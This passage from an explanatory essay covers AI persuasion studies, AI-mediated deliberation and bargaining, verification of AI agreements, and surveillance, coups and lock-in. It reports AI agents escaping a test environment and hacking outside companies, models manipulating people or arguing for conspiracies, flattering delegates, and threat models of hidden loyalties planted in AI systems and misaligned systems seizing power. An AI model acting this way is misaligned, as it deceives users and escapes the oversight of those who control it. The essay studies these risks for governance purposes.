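A rule that chatbots must identify themselves would cost little and respect people's right to know what they are talking to. But it may do little to reduce persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosing who pays for a chatbot and what it is trying to achieve might help more, because people would know in which direction its claims may be biased.

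Specific corrections work better, at least immediately. After the first conspiracy experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell 19 points, to below its starting level. But a dishonest operator would not make such corrections, so someone else would have to identify the victims and get their attention.

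The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure and prohibits some manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might not cover a slight bias spread over millions of conversations, because the harm to each person is small.

Before releasing a model, developers can test how often it manipulates people and how well the manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, some talked to a model given only a hidden goal, and the rest read one-sided information cards. On public policy, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to do so and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal, yet the two versions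 changed opinions about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less success.

Tests therefore have to measure how people's beliefs change, because counting manipulative phrases alone would miss much of the danger. They also have to measure each subject separately, since the model did best on investments and worst on health. Testers should also check whether a model will promote falsehoods on request. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. Safeguards are evidently possible, and the independent evaluators that Forethought proposes could check whether other models have them. However, a determined group could avoid these safeguards and checks by training a small open model for persuasion, as the 2025 experiments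 showed.

An AI assistant working for the reader could still help when the persuader ignores the rules. Forethought proposes "rhetoric highlighting", which would mark persuasive but potentially misleading language. The experiments suggest that looking mainly for emotional wording would miss the most effective persuasion, because the most effective chatbots relied on many plausible facts. A better assistant would look for missing context, trace important claims to their sources and identify conclusions the facts do not support. Users would also have to trust the assistant, and the people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

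Such an assistant could also slow the conversation down, for instance by checking claims and passing on only a few at a time. This would remove the persuader's advantage in speed, and the user would lose little if the extra claims were padding. But even at human speed, the AI in the 2026 experiments was as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and it can talk to millions of people at once.

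## Tools for making and keeping agreements

Even with accurate forecasts, two governments that don't trust each other to stop an arms race need terms that both prefer to racing, a way to check that the other side is keeping them, and a penalty that makes cheating not worth the risk. Coordination technology can help with each of these. AI systems are already fairly useful for finding terms, but Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes monitoring as a bottleneck for international agreements and one of the harder things to automate.

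### Mapping opinions and drafting common ground

Opinion-mapping software, such as Pol.is and Remesh, lets large numbers of people post short statements and vote on one another's. It groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that win support in every group. If 95 percent of one camp and 10 percent of the other accept a statement, a council can see where the conflict lies. A statement with 70 percent support in both camps may be the start of a policy. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that these systems work with votes on separate statements and make little use of people's reasons. Voting cannot reveal a statement that both camps could accept unless someone posts it.

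An AI mediator can try to write a statement that a group will agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 5,734 people in Britain. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as ranked-choice votes, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner and vote again on revised versions.

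In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a generous bonus for writing the statements that the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

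The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. Groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement converged about as much, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the procedure, whoever writes the draft.

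The machine gave weight to minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities averaged 29 percent of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after members had criticised them. Still, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In a later trial with 200 people who matched the British population, support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no experts and the machine does not check facts, so it would turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement.

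Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, though they did not see what the AI would produce.

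### Newer trials

A group can happily agree on the wrong answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps groups choose well by asking 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw some facts about each candidate, but each member also had private facts, so each member's information favoured a different candidate. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

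In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged it would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued for another option, but had no access to the candidates' ratings. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate. Of the 46 groups where it wrote to members privately, 26 did (56.5 percent), as did 26 of the 46 where it wrote to the whole group. Only unanimous votes could count as successes, and groups with GPT-5 were more likely to be unanimous, so part of the gain may come from members agreeing more easily.

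An earlier and larger trial, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), was less encouraging. It asked 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o, an older model, got them to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions. The two trials differed in the model, the task and what the facilitator did, so it is unclear why the later one had better results. In a charity-allocation task in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), participants felt about as satisfied and as well heard with an AI facilitator as without one.

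Tessler and colleagues think their method could scale to hundreds of people, because a modern model can read a thousand opinions at once, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This saves people time, but they have to trust that the representative has understood them.

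### Bargaining through delegates

Forethought describes a similar arrangement for negotiations. Each party tells an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates bargain through a neutral system that can receive private information from each side without passing it on. The delegates then return with a proposal and an explanation of why getting more would be difficult.

Much of the benefit would come from trading across issues. Suppose two states are negotiating over how many inspections to allow and when a weapons limit should start. For the first state, getting its way on inspections is worth 8 points and getting its way on the start date is worth 2. For the second, these values are reversed. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points, but if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 8. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026)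 cites research from 1996 which found that negotiators routinely miss such trades, even in cooperative settings.

A delegate that aims to please may also fail the people it represents by telling them what they like to hear instead of what serves them. Forethought considers this problem unsolved and recommends practising on low-stakes questions, such as the temperature of an office.

### A limit on every mediator

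Suppose a buyer values something at v, and parting with it would cost the seller c. Each knows only their own number, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A sale can benefit both whenever v is greater than c. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure can bring about exactly those sales if both parties join voluntarily, look after their own interests and receive no outside subsidy. Buyers act as if they value the thing less than they do, and sellers as if it costs them more (Core2Learn, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*), so some sales that would benefit both fail.

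In this example the loss has an exact size. Write d for v − c, the total gain from a sale. Positive values of d have density 1 − d, so if both numbers were known, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6

Under the best possible procedure for private numbers, the parties trade only when d is at least 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ (from 1/4 to 1) d(1 − d) dd = 9/64

which is about 84 percent of 1/6.

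A simple game achieves this. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. When each responds as well as possible to the other's strategy, a buyer who values the good at v can offer 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller who values it at c can ask 2c/3 + 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the buyer offers 0.483 and the seller asks 0.517, so they miss a sale worth 0.2. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales are missed, but they are the least valuable ones.

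The loss can be larger under other patterns of values and costs. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. McAfee showed that the proportional loss tends to be greatest where there is little to gain overall. It shrinks towards zero in markets with many buyers and sellers, but that does not help two nuclear powers negotiating with each other.

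A more intelligent mediator cannot beat 84 percent in the uniform case, because the limit comes from what the parties have reason to reveal. But people who haggle badly may fall well short of that limit, and an AI mediator could help them get closer.

### What checked facts can change

*Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) notes that if both numbers are public, the parties can set a price that lies between them and complete every worthwhile sale. An inspector who could verify both numbers would therefore raise the average gain from 9/64 to the full 1/6.

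Verifying only one number is trickier. Suppose an audit reveals the seller's cost, c. If the rules then fix the price at c, every worthwhile sale goes ahead, but the seller gains nothing and has no reason to allow the audit. If the seller may instead name a final price, the most profitable one is (1 + c)/2, and the average total gain is only 1/8, less than the best procedure achieves without an audit. The parties therefore need to agree how they will use the verified facts before anyone verifies them.

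*Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between AI agents, includes a form of disclosure that reveals whether a trade can benefit both sides without revealing exactly how much each side values what is being traded. This could be enough to keep negotiators from walking away from a possible deal, although they might still fail to agree on a price.

Verification works best on facts that leave records, such as production costs or the number of chips in a warehouse, but an auditor has no such record of how much a government fears its rival.

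### Inspection without disclosure

Parties often refuse inspection because it would expose their secrets. Structured transparency lets somebody learn the answer to an agreed question without seeing all the data behind it. Suppose laboratory A has promised laboratory B not to train AI models above a certain size. On Forethought's design, a confidential inspection would go roughly like this:

1. A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether any training run since March exceeded the limit.
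2. A gives the auditor access to its records in a secure computing environment.
3. The auditor searches the records, tests possible explanations against them and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
4. It sends both laboratories its answers, along with an assessment of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it.
5. The operator deletes A's data.

Laboratory B has to trust that the auditor is unbiased, and laboratory A has to trust that it will not leak. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* proposes hardware that cryptographically proves which code it is running, so that neither laboratory has to trust the operator. But this proves nothing about the records. A could keep a second set of chips out of its records, and somebody would have to count chips, monitor power use or talk to staff to discover them. Forethought thinks the most useful versions would need to be very reliable,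 and suggests financial audits and supply chains as early applications.

The same approach could help the public check an institution. In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An oversight body could use an AI system to compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and pass contradictions to human investigators. Existing watchdogs could use a basic version on data they already receive, but continuous access would probably require new laws. An institution might still falsify the records it hands over, and a false alarm could damage the reputation of a department that makes no more errors than most. A government could also use similar monitoring on its citizens.

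### When compliance pays

An inspection does not have to catch every cheat. Let g be what a party gains by cheating undetected, compared with complying, and L what it loses if the others detect it. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

p ≥ g / (g + L)

With g = 3 and L = 6, a one in three chance of detection is enough.

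The chance of catching a violation also depends on how long the cheat needs to finish. Suppose monitoring has a 10 percent chance of catching a violation each month, independently of the other months. Over four months, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, which just meets the requirement. Over three months, it is only 27 percent. Early detection also reduces g, because the other side can respond before it has fallen far behind.

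False accusations weaken the incentive to comply. If an honest party has a 10 percent chance of wrongly suffering the penalty, it loses 0.6 on average even when it complies, and the chance of detecting a real violation has to rise from 33 to 40 percent to make up for this.

The most worrying case is a very large prize. If a government believes that secretly developing a decisive AI system is worth 60, and the penalty is still 6, the chance of detection must be about 91 percent to deter it. Better inspection may not be enough, and the parties would also need larger penalties or a way to make cheating less rewarding.

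### How far verification of AI agreements has come

Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on hardware, because training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains the usual approach, in which an agreement sets a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors verify how the parties use everything above it. The paper covers only technical feasibility and excludes consumer graphics cards, so it does not establish whether a party could cheat using them.

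*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concluded that verification is likely feasible for many agreements, even if needed very soon, but only with substantial political will and some participation by the countries concerned. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power and to spread training over several sites. Inspectors may also struggle to tell what a chip is doing when its owner wants to hide it.

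A month later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) set out six layers of verification, meant to cover one another's weaknesses. Open problems include finding secret backdoors in huge numbers of chips and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. Another is that an AI model can give slightly different results when it runs the same task twice, so an inspector who repeats a calculation cannot always expect an exact match.

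The most drastic plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would require inspections of data centres and devices on chips that allow remote deactivation. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose compliance nobody could verify. This puts the burden of proof on owners, which solves many technical problems for the inspectors but makes it harder to persuade governments to accept the treaty.

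Rules inside one country may be easier to check. *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published in August 2026 after about a week's work, proposes several such rules and considers how companies might evade them.

| Possible rule | How to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least 70 percent of computing power on serving outside customers | Auditors with extensive access, and interviews with whistleblowers | An outside firm could generate training data and send it back |
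| Spend at least 25 percent on safety research and publish the results | Auditors check that the company publishes | Companies may keep their best methods out of published work, making it less relevant |
| Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors examine what each model is doing | Someone must decide what counts as AI research |
| Keep existential risk below a set level, such as 1 percent a month | Several outside assessors estimate the risk | Companies would press the assessors for low estimates |

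The publication rule is clever because it reduces g. A company that secretly used its safety allowance to make models more capable would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. The limit on risk is closest to what regulators care about, but an estimate of existential risk is much harder to check than a company's use of its chips.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it.

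Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a letter whose signatories fear that AI systems that automate AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* illustrates that laboratories have reason to fear even discussing a deal, because a failed negotiation could leak how advanced each of them is.

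Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary; the letter does not ask for an immediate one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had similarly proposed an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. It argued that even people who disagree about whether to halt should be able to agree that humanity ought to have the option.

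Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the industry might have to pace development after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, without waiting for governments. Signing a letter commits the signer to little, so these statements are better evidence that people want verification than that their employers would accept it.

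### Arbitration and commitment devices

Detecting a breach deters people only if a penalty follows. Courts can impose one, but if a lawsuit costs more than the deal is worth, the parties may never make the deal. To address this, Forethought proposes automated arbitration. An AI system would read the contract and confirm its interpretation with both parties before they sign. If a dispute arose, it would gather documents and messages, interview each side, consider the case by legal and ordinary moral standards, and explain its decision. Either party could pay a small fee for a fuller automated review, or pay more to involve human auditors and eventually the courts.

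Language models can already do basic versions of much of this. They are weaker at deciding what happened in the physical world when the two sides' evidence conflicts. The losing party also needs a reason to believe the system was neutral. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside ordinary arbitration, without giving the AI's decisions any effect, and comparing the results.

A commitment device makes a promise credible by changing what happens if a party breaks it. For example, the parties could put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays it out as the arbitrator decides. Under the compliance condition, the loss L must be at least g(1 − p)/p. If g is 3 and the chance of detection p is 20 percent, L must be at least 12. A company that would lose 6 in reputation could make its promise credible by depositing another 6. A deposit can therefore partly make up for weak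 inspection, if the company can afford it and the arbitrator is honest.

No court can reliably seize a deposit from a great power that breaks an agreement. Remote deactivation of chips might do a similar job, since a government that let an international council switch off its chips would find it harder to break its word. But an enemy who captured the controls could also disable that government's data centres.

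Assurance contracts help when nobody wants to go first, because each pledge takes effect only when enough others have made the same pledge. Five laboratories could each promise to pause if the other four did, and none would risk pausing alone. In a "dominant" assurance contract, the organiser also pays those who pledged if too few others join, so signing is worthwhile even for someone who expects the contract to fail.

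### Collusion and extortion

An agreement among AI laboratories to slow down is structured much like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply, and the same tools would serve both. Forethought warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices, criminals find partners and small groups plot coups. Coup plotters currently risk being reported by anyone they approach. A confidential matchmaker could remove much of that risk by revealing the plot to each officer only after enough others had agreed to join. Small groups with a clear common interest already organise more easily than the public does, and tyrants have often tried to limit whom their subjects could meet.

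Forethought nevertheless expects some versions of these tools to be worth speeding up. It argues that the benefits are very large, that people will build the tools anyway, and that better coordination would also help the rest of society resist plots. The last point depends on who gets the tools first. Businesses have good commercial reasons to buy negotiation software, while diplomats will probably adopt it more slowly. Confidential monitoring needs a large investment and spreads its benefits widely, so it is a better candidate for charitable or government money.

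Providers could publish the parties and terms of the agreements they enforce while keeping the evidence sealed. Inspecting a laboratory may require confidential records, but the public can still know who signed the agreement and what it says. A price-fixing ring, by contrast, has to hide the agreement itself. Disclosure would hamper some legitimate uses, such as early peace talks, and plotters could run their own software. But it would at least keep them from using the most trusted services.

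Commitment devices also make threats credible, as Kokotajlo noted. Suppose a state threatens to destroy satellites worth 10 to its neighbour unless it is paid 6, and the attack would cost the attacker 4. The neighbour can refuse, because carrying out the threat would leave the attacker worse off. But if the attacker sets up a system that will strike automatically unless the money arrives, and that nobody can turn off, refusing means losing 10, so the neighbour is better off paying 6.

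The neighbour could protect itself by committing never to pay, as long as the attacker learns of this in time. Each side then has a reason to commit first, and if both commit at once, the strike goes ahead and they lose 14 between them. Even an escrow deposit can support extortion, because an attacker who will forfeit 5 for failing to strike loses 1 less by striking than by holding back. Arbitrators would therefore have to read the commitments they are asked to enforce and refuse to enforce threats, much as courts refuse to enforce promises made under duress.

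### Committing too early

A well-meant agreement can be a mistake, and better enforcement technology makes the mistake harder to undo. Suppose a permanent treaty has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Signing it now is worth 2 units on average. If waiting a year would do 1 unit of harm but reveal which case is true, the treaty could be signed only if it were good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units on average. A permanent treaty about values or political power could amount to lock-in, and a year of study might not reveal whether it was wise.

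Technical limits can become outdated quickly. A treaty might set its compute threshold just low enough to prevent a certain dangerous model. If the computing power needed to build that model then halved every year, after three years a developer could build it with about an eighth of the permitted amount. Another risk is that AI delegates could make hundreds of binding deals before the people they represent understand how the terms interact.

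Forethought proposes "charter tech", tools that would read a draft constitution or treaty, predict how people would behave under it, search for ways to abuse it and suggest safer wording. A faction could use the same tools to find loopholes, so Forethought wants them to be widely available. The predictions are conditional forecasts about a political system, which have so far been difficult for AI forecasters. If the tools found no problems in a treaty, that would therefore be weak grounds for making it permanent.

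Waiting to sign is also risky, because a state that is ahead next year may refuse terms it would accept today, when nobody knows who will lead. The parties could sign early and keep the right to withdraw, but the promise means less if withdrawing is easy. A fixed expiry date keeps the treaty from being permanent, though each side may spend the last year preparing to race. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by requiring a decision on renewal well before the expiry date and keeping inspections in force until the treaty ends.

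## Surveillance, automated force and lasting control

An expiry date in a treaty or a constitution works only if the people in power respect it or somebody else can force them to. Until now, a ruler who wanted to ignore such limits has needed the help of many people, any of whom could refuse. Surveillance and automated force could let a ruler do without most of them.

### People who can refuse

Rulers need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state and workers to produce what it taxes. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The forces around the Russian parliament never stormed it, some soldiers changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

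A coup is more likely to fail the more people it needs. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so a refusal can spread, and so can the belief that the coup has already won. Neither would affect a machine built to obey.

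A plotter might need to automate only the army units around the capital. Automated labour would more gradually weaken people's ability to check those in power by refusing to cooperate, because a general strike cannot shut down power stations that run without workers.

Human refusal to follow orders has never been a dependable protection, though. Soldiers have fired on crowds in many countries, and soldiers carry out military coups. Automated forces that reliably followed the law could make such coups harder, so their effect depends heavily on whom they obey.

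### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. The simplest is for AI systems to be openly loyal to a leader. A president could insist that the army's new AI systems take orders from the president's office, or the head of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head. Either change could look like an ordinary efficiency measure. A lawful commander who wanted to seize power would need only a military system that obeys all of the commander's instructions.

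An AI system can also have a hidden loyalty, which means it does its official job and passes its tests but serves somebody else at a critical moment. One engineer with enough access might be able to plant such a loyalty during training, and the plotter would not need to hold public office. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on, so it might reach several government departments before anyone thought to look for it.

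The third route is exclusive access to advanced capabilities. Developers can use a new system before they release it, and automated research could turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose the output of a company's AI systems doubles every six months and its nearest rival is six months behind, so the company has twice its rival's output. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead gives the company 2⁶, or 64, times its rival's output. A few executives or officials might then have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers, with no humans among them who could alert the press.

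The routes can combine, since a group with exclusive access could use its systems to plant hidden loyalties elsewhere. This is a threat model, and nobody has carried out such a coup. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, finds the model convincing but notes that it is new and has been little studied empirically. The post adds two mechanisms, enhanced surveillance and AI systems successfully aligned to bad values. The coup model depends on AI systems performing as well as the people they replace in a confused and violent situation, and on the plotters' opponents lacking comparable systems.

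Coup plotters would also be in danger from their own AI systems. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust these systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to control the systems at the same time. An attempted coup would therefore make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it also makes reckless ones more dangerous to everyone else.

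### What AI adds to surveillance

Cameras, phones and payment systems already collect more data than any police force could review. Suppose the police want to watch a million people around the clock. If one officer can follow ten video feeds, they need 100,000 officers on duty at a time, or 300,000 across three shifts. If software discards all but a thousandth of the footage, they need 300 in total. The gain is even greater for conversations and messages, because software can now summarise what people said as well as search for keywords.

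The best evidence of how a government uses such systems comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads local police to buy facial-recognition software, and whether the software then reduces unrest. They combined data on political events, government contracts and the software that Chinese firms developed. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, the data covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts issued between 2013 and 2019.

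The analysis followed each prefecture, a large administrative district, quarter by quarter and adjusted for nationwide changes. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore isolated unrest they could attribute to local weather on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm may keep people at home, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software three months later. The effect estimated this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software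 needs.

To test whether the software worked, the researchers looked at weather that normally makes unrest more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already built up more AI capacity. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, which counts against the explanation that these places were simply richer or more modern. Police forces with more facial-recognition AI also later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, a small example of a state needing fewer people to keep order.

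Spending on repression also funded innovation. Within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest, a firm was producing about 49 percent more software products, including commercial ones, and was three times as likely to export. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which the regime's purchases improve the technology, which in turn strengthens the regime. The market for AI surveillance extends well beyond China, with one of their sources listing purchases in 75 countries and sellers in Germany and Israel as well as China.

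They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their measure of unrest also depends on what gets reported. Censorship is unlikely to explain the rise in purchases, because purchases rose similarly after protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. But censorship could make the software look more successful than it was if police forces that are good at watching people are also good at suppressing news. Protests may also have become rarer because people grew afraid to show their grievances, rather than because they had fewer.

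### How a regime could last

Dictators die, their successors quarrel, officials lose faith and foreign armies invade. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to remove each of these causes of change. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The founders of an institution record its goals in detail. Written rules need interpretation, so they also store AI systems that understand the goals and can apply them to new cases.
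2. They keep digital copies of all this in many places, compare them regularly and repair any differences.
3. They staff the institution with copies of the stored systems. No one grows old, and no successor arrives with different aims.
4. They test working copies against the originals. If a copy's goals have drifted, they replace it, and they put hard new questions to fresh copies.
5. AI systems with the same goals run the police and the army, so nobody inside can rebel. If the institution begins with most of the world's economic and military power, nobody outside can overthrow it.

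Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The same methods could preserve a ban on torture or a dictator's whims. They argue only that this is feasible, not that anyone would do it.

The premise about storage is the strongest. Suppose each bit of a file has a chance e of flipping between yearly checks, and a majority vote among nine copies corrects it. The vote fails only if at least five copies flip, which has a probability of about

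126 × e⁵

If e is one in a million, a trillion-bit file would have about a one in eight million chance of any uncorrected error in a billion years. This assumes that errors strike each copy independently. The estimate would not hold if the checking software had a fault or an insider altered all nine copies.

A file that records a goal is easier to preserve than the goal's meaning. If the goal is the welfare of all citizens, somebody will eventually ask whether a digital mind is a citizen. A fresh copy of the original interpreter can answer, but its answer may depend on how the question is worded and what background it receives. Whoever briefs the interpreter would have some influence over the goal. Letting the copies learn more about the world would help them judge, but would also give them more opportunity to change.

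The copying premise depends on developers being able to give an AI system the intended goals. If they cannot, the institution may preserve goals that nobody chose. Cross-checking between copies doesn't solve this, because copies that share a mistake will agree with one another. Systems with varied designs would catch more errors, but they would also disagree more about what the goals require.

Enforcement is the hardest premise to assess. If a regime has a constant chance h of falling each year, its chance of lasting T years is

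(1 − h)ᵀ

A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. At 0.1 percent, that rises to 693 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual chance of falling must be below about one in 1.4 million. No institution's record could support such an estimate, and a single unforeseen invention or a split among the founders might be enough to end the regime. But the prospect of it falling in 700 years would be little comfort to people living under it. Technology that made a dictatorship ten times less likely to fall each year would be a disaster even if the argument about millions of years were wrong.

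The institution also has to become dominant first. Several rival powers could each use these methods at home and still fight one another, or an agreement between them could create a single institution that none could later leave.

### The case for watching everyone

The strongest case for intensive surveillance starts from the possibility that some invention will let a few people destroy civilisation. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot uninvent a technology.

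Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because others would make the same discovery. Nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Harsh punishment would deter most people, but some would destroy a city even if they died doing it. In reality, nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and he regards this as luck.

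According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably settle disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

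Surveillance would help with only some of the dangers he has in mind.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing, and a way to make every state provide it |
| States gain by striking first | A weapon that makes a first strike safe for the attacker | Strong global governance; domestic surveillance could even make conflict worse |
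| Many people each gain by doing a little harm | A more severe form of global warming | Penalties after the fact, and global governance to stop states leaving the cost to others |

For the first danger, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output, and savings from reducing ordinary crime might cover that. A state that refused to join because it valued privacy would put everyone else at risk, so he would not let it opt out.

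He asks for so much because stopping almost every attack would not be enough. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the system stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight cities would still be lost. But the one in a million is a guess. Most violent people do not want to end civilisation, and many of those who do would lack the patience or skill to use the technology. Learning more about them would reduce the uncertainty and cost far less than watching everyone.

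Bostrom writes that a general ability to survive inventions like an easily made pathogen that could kill billions would require worldwide real-time surveillance. In some cases, he adds, the surveillance would have to exist before the invention. Waiting for proof of the danger may therefore mean acting too late. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about this argument, complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers such a technology. That condition is important, but the reading is a little too narrow because it leaves out the surveillance that might be needed beforehand.

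### Abuse, error and narrower monitoring

Bostrom deliberately says little about the drawbacks, but he does not treat them as minor. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its way of life on everyone else and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Police in China bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest, which illustrates the first concern.

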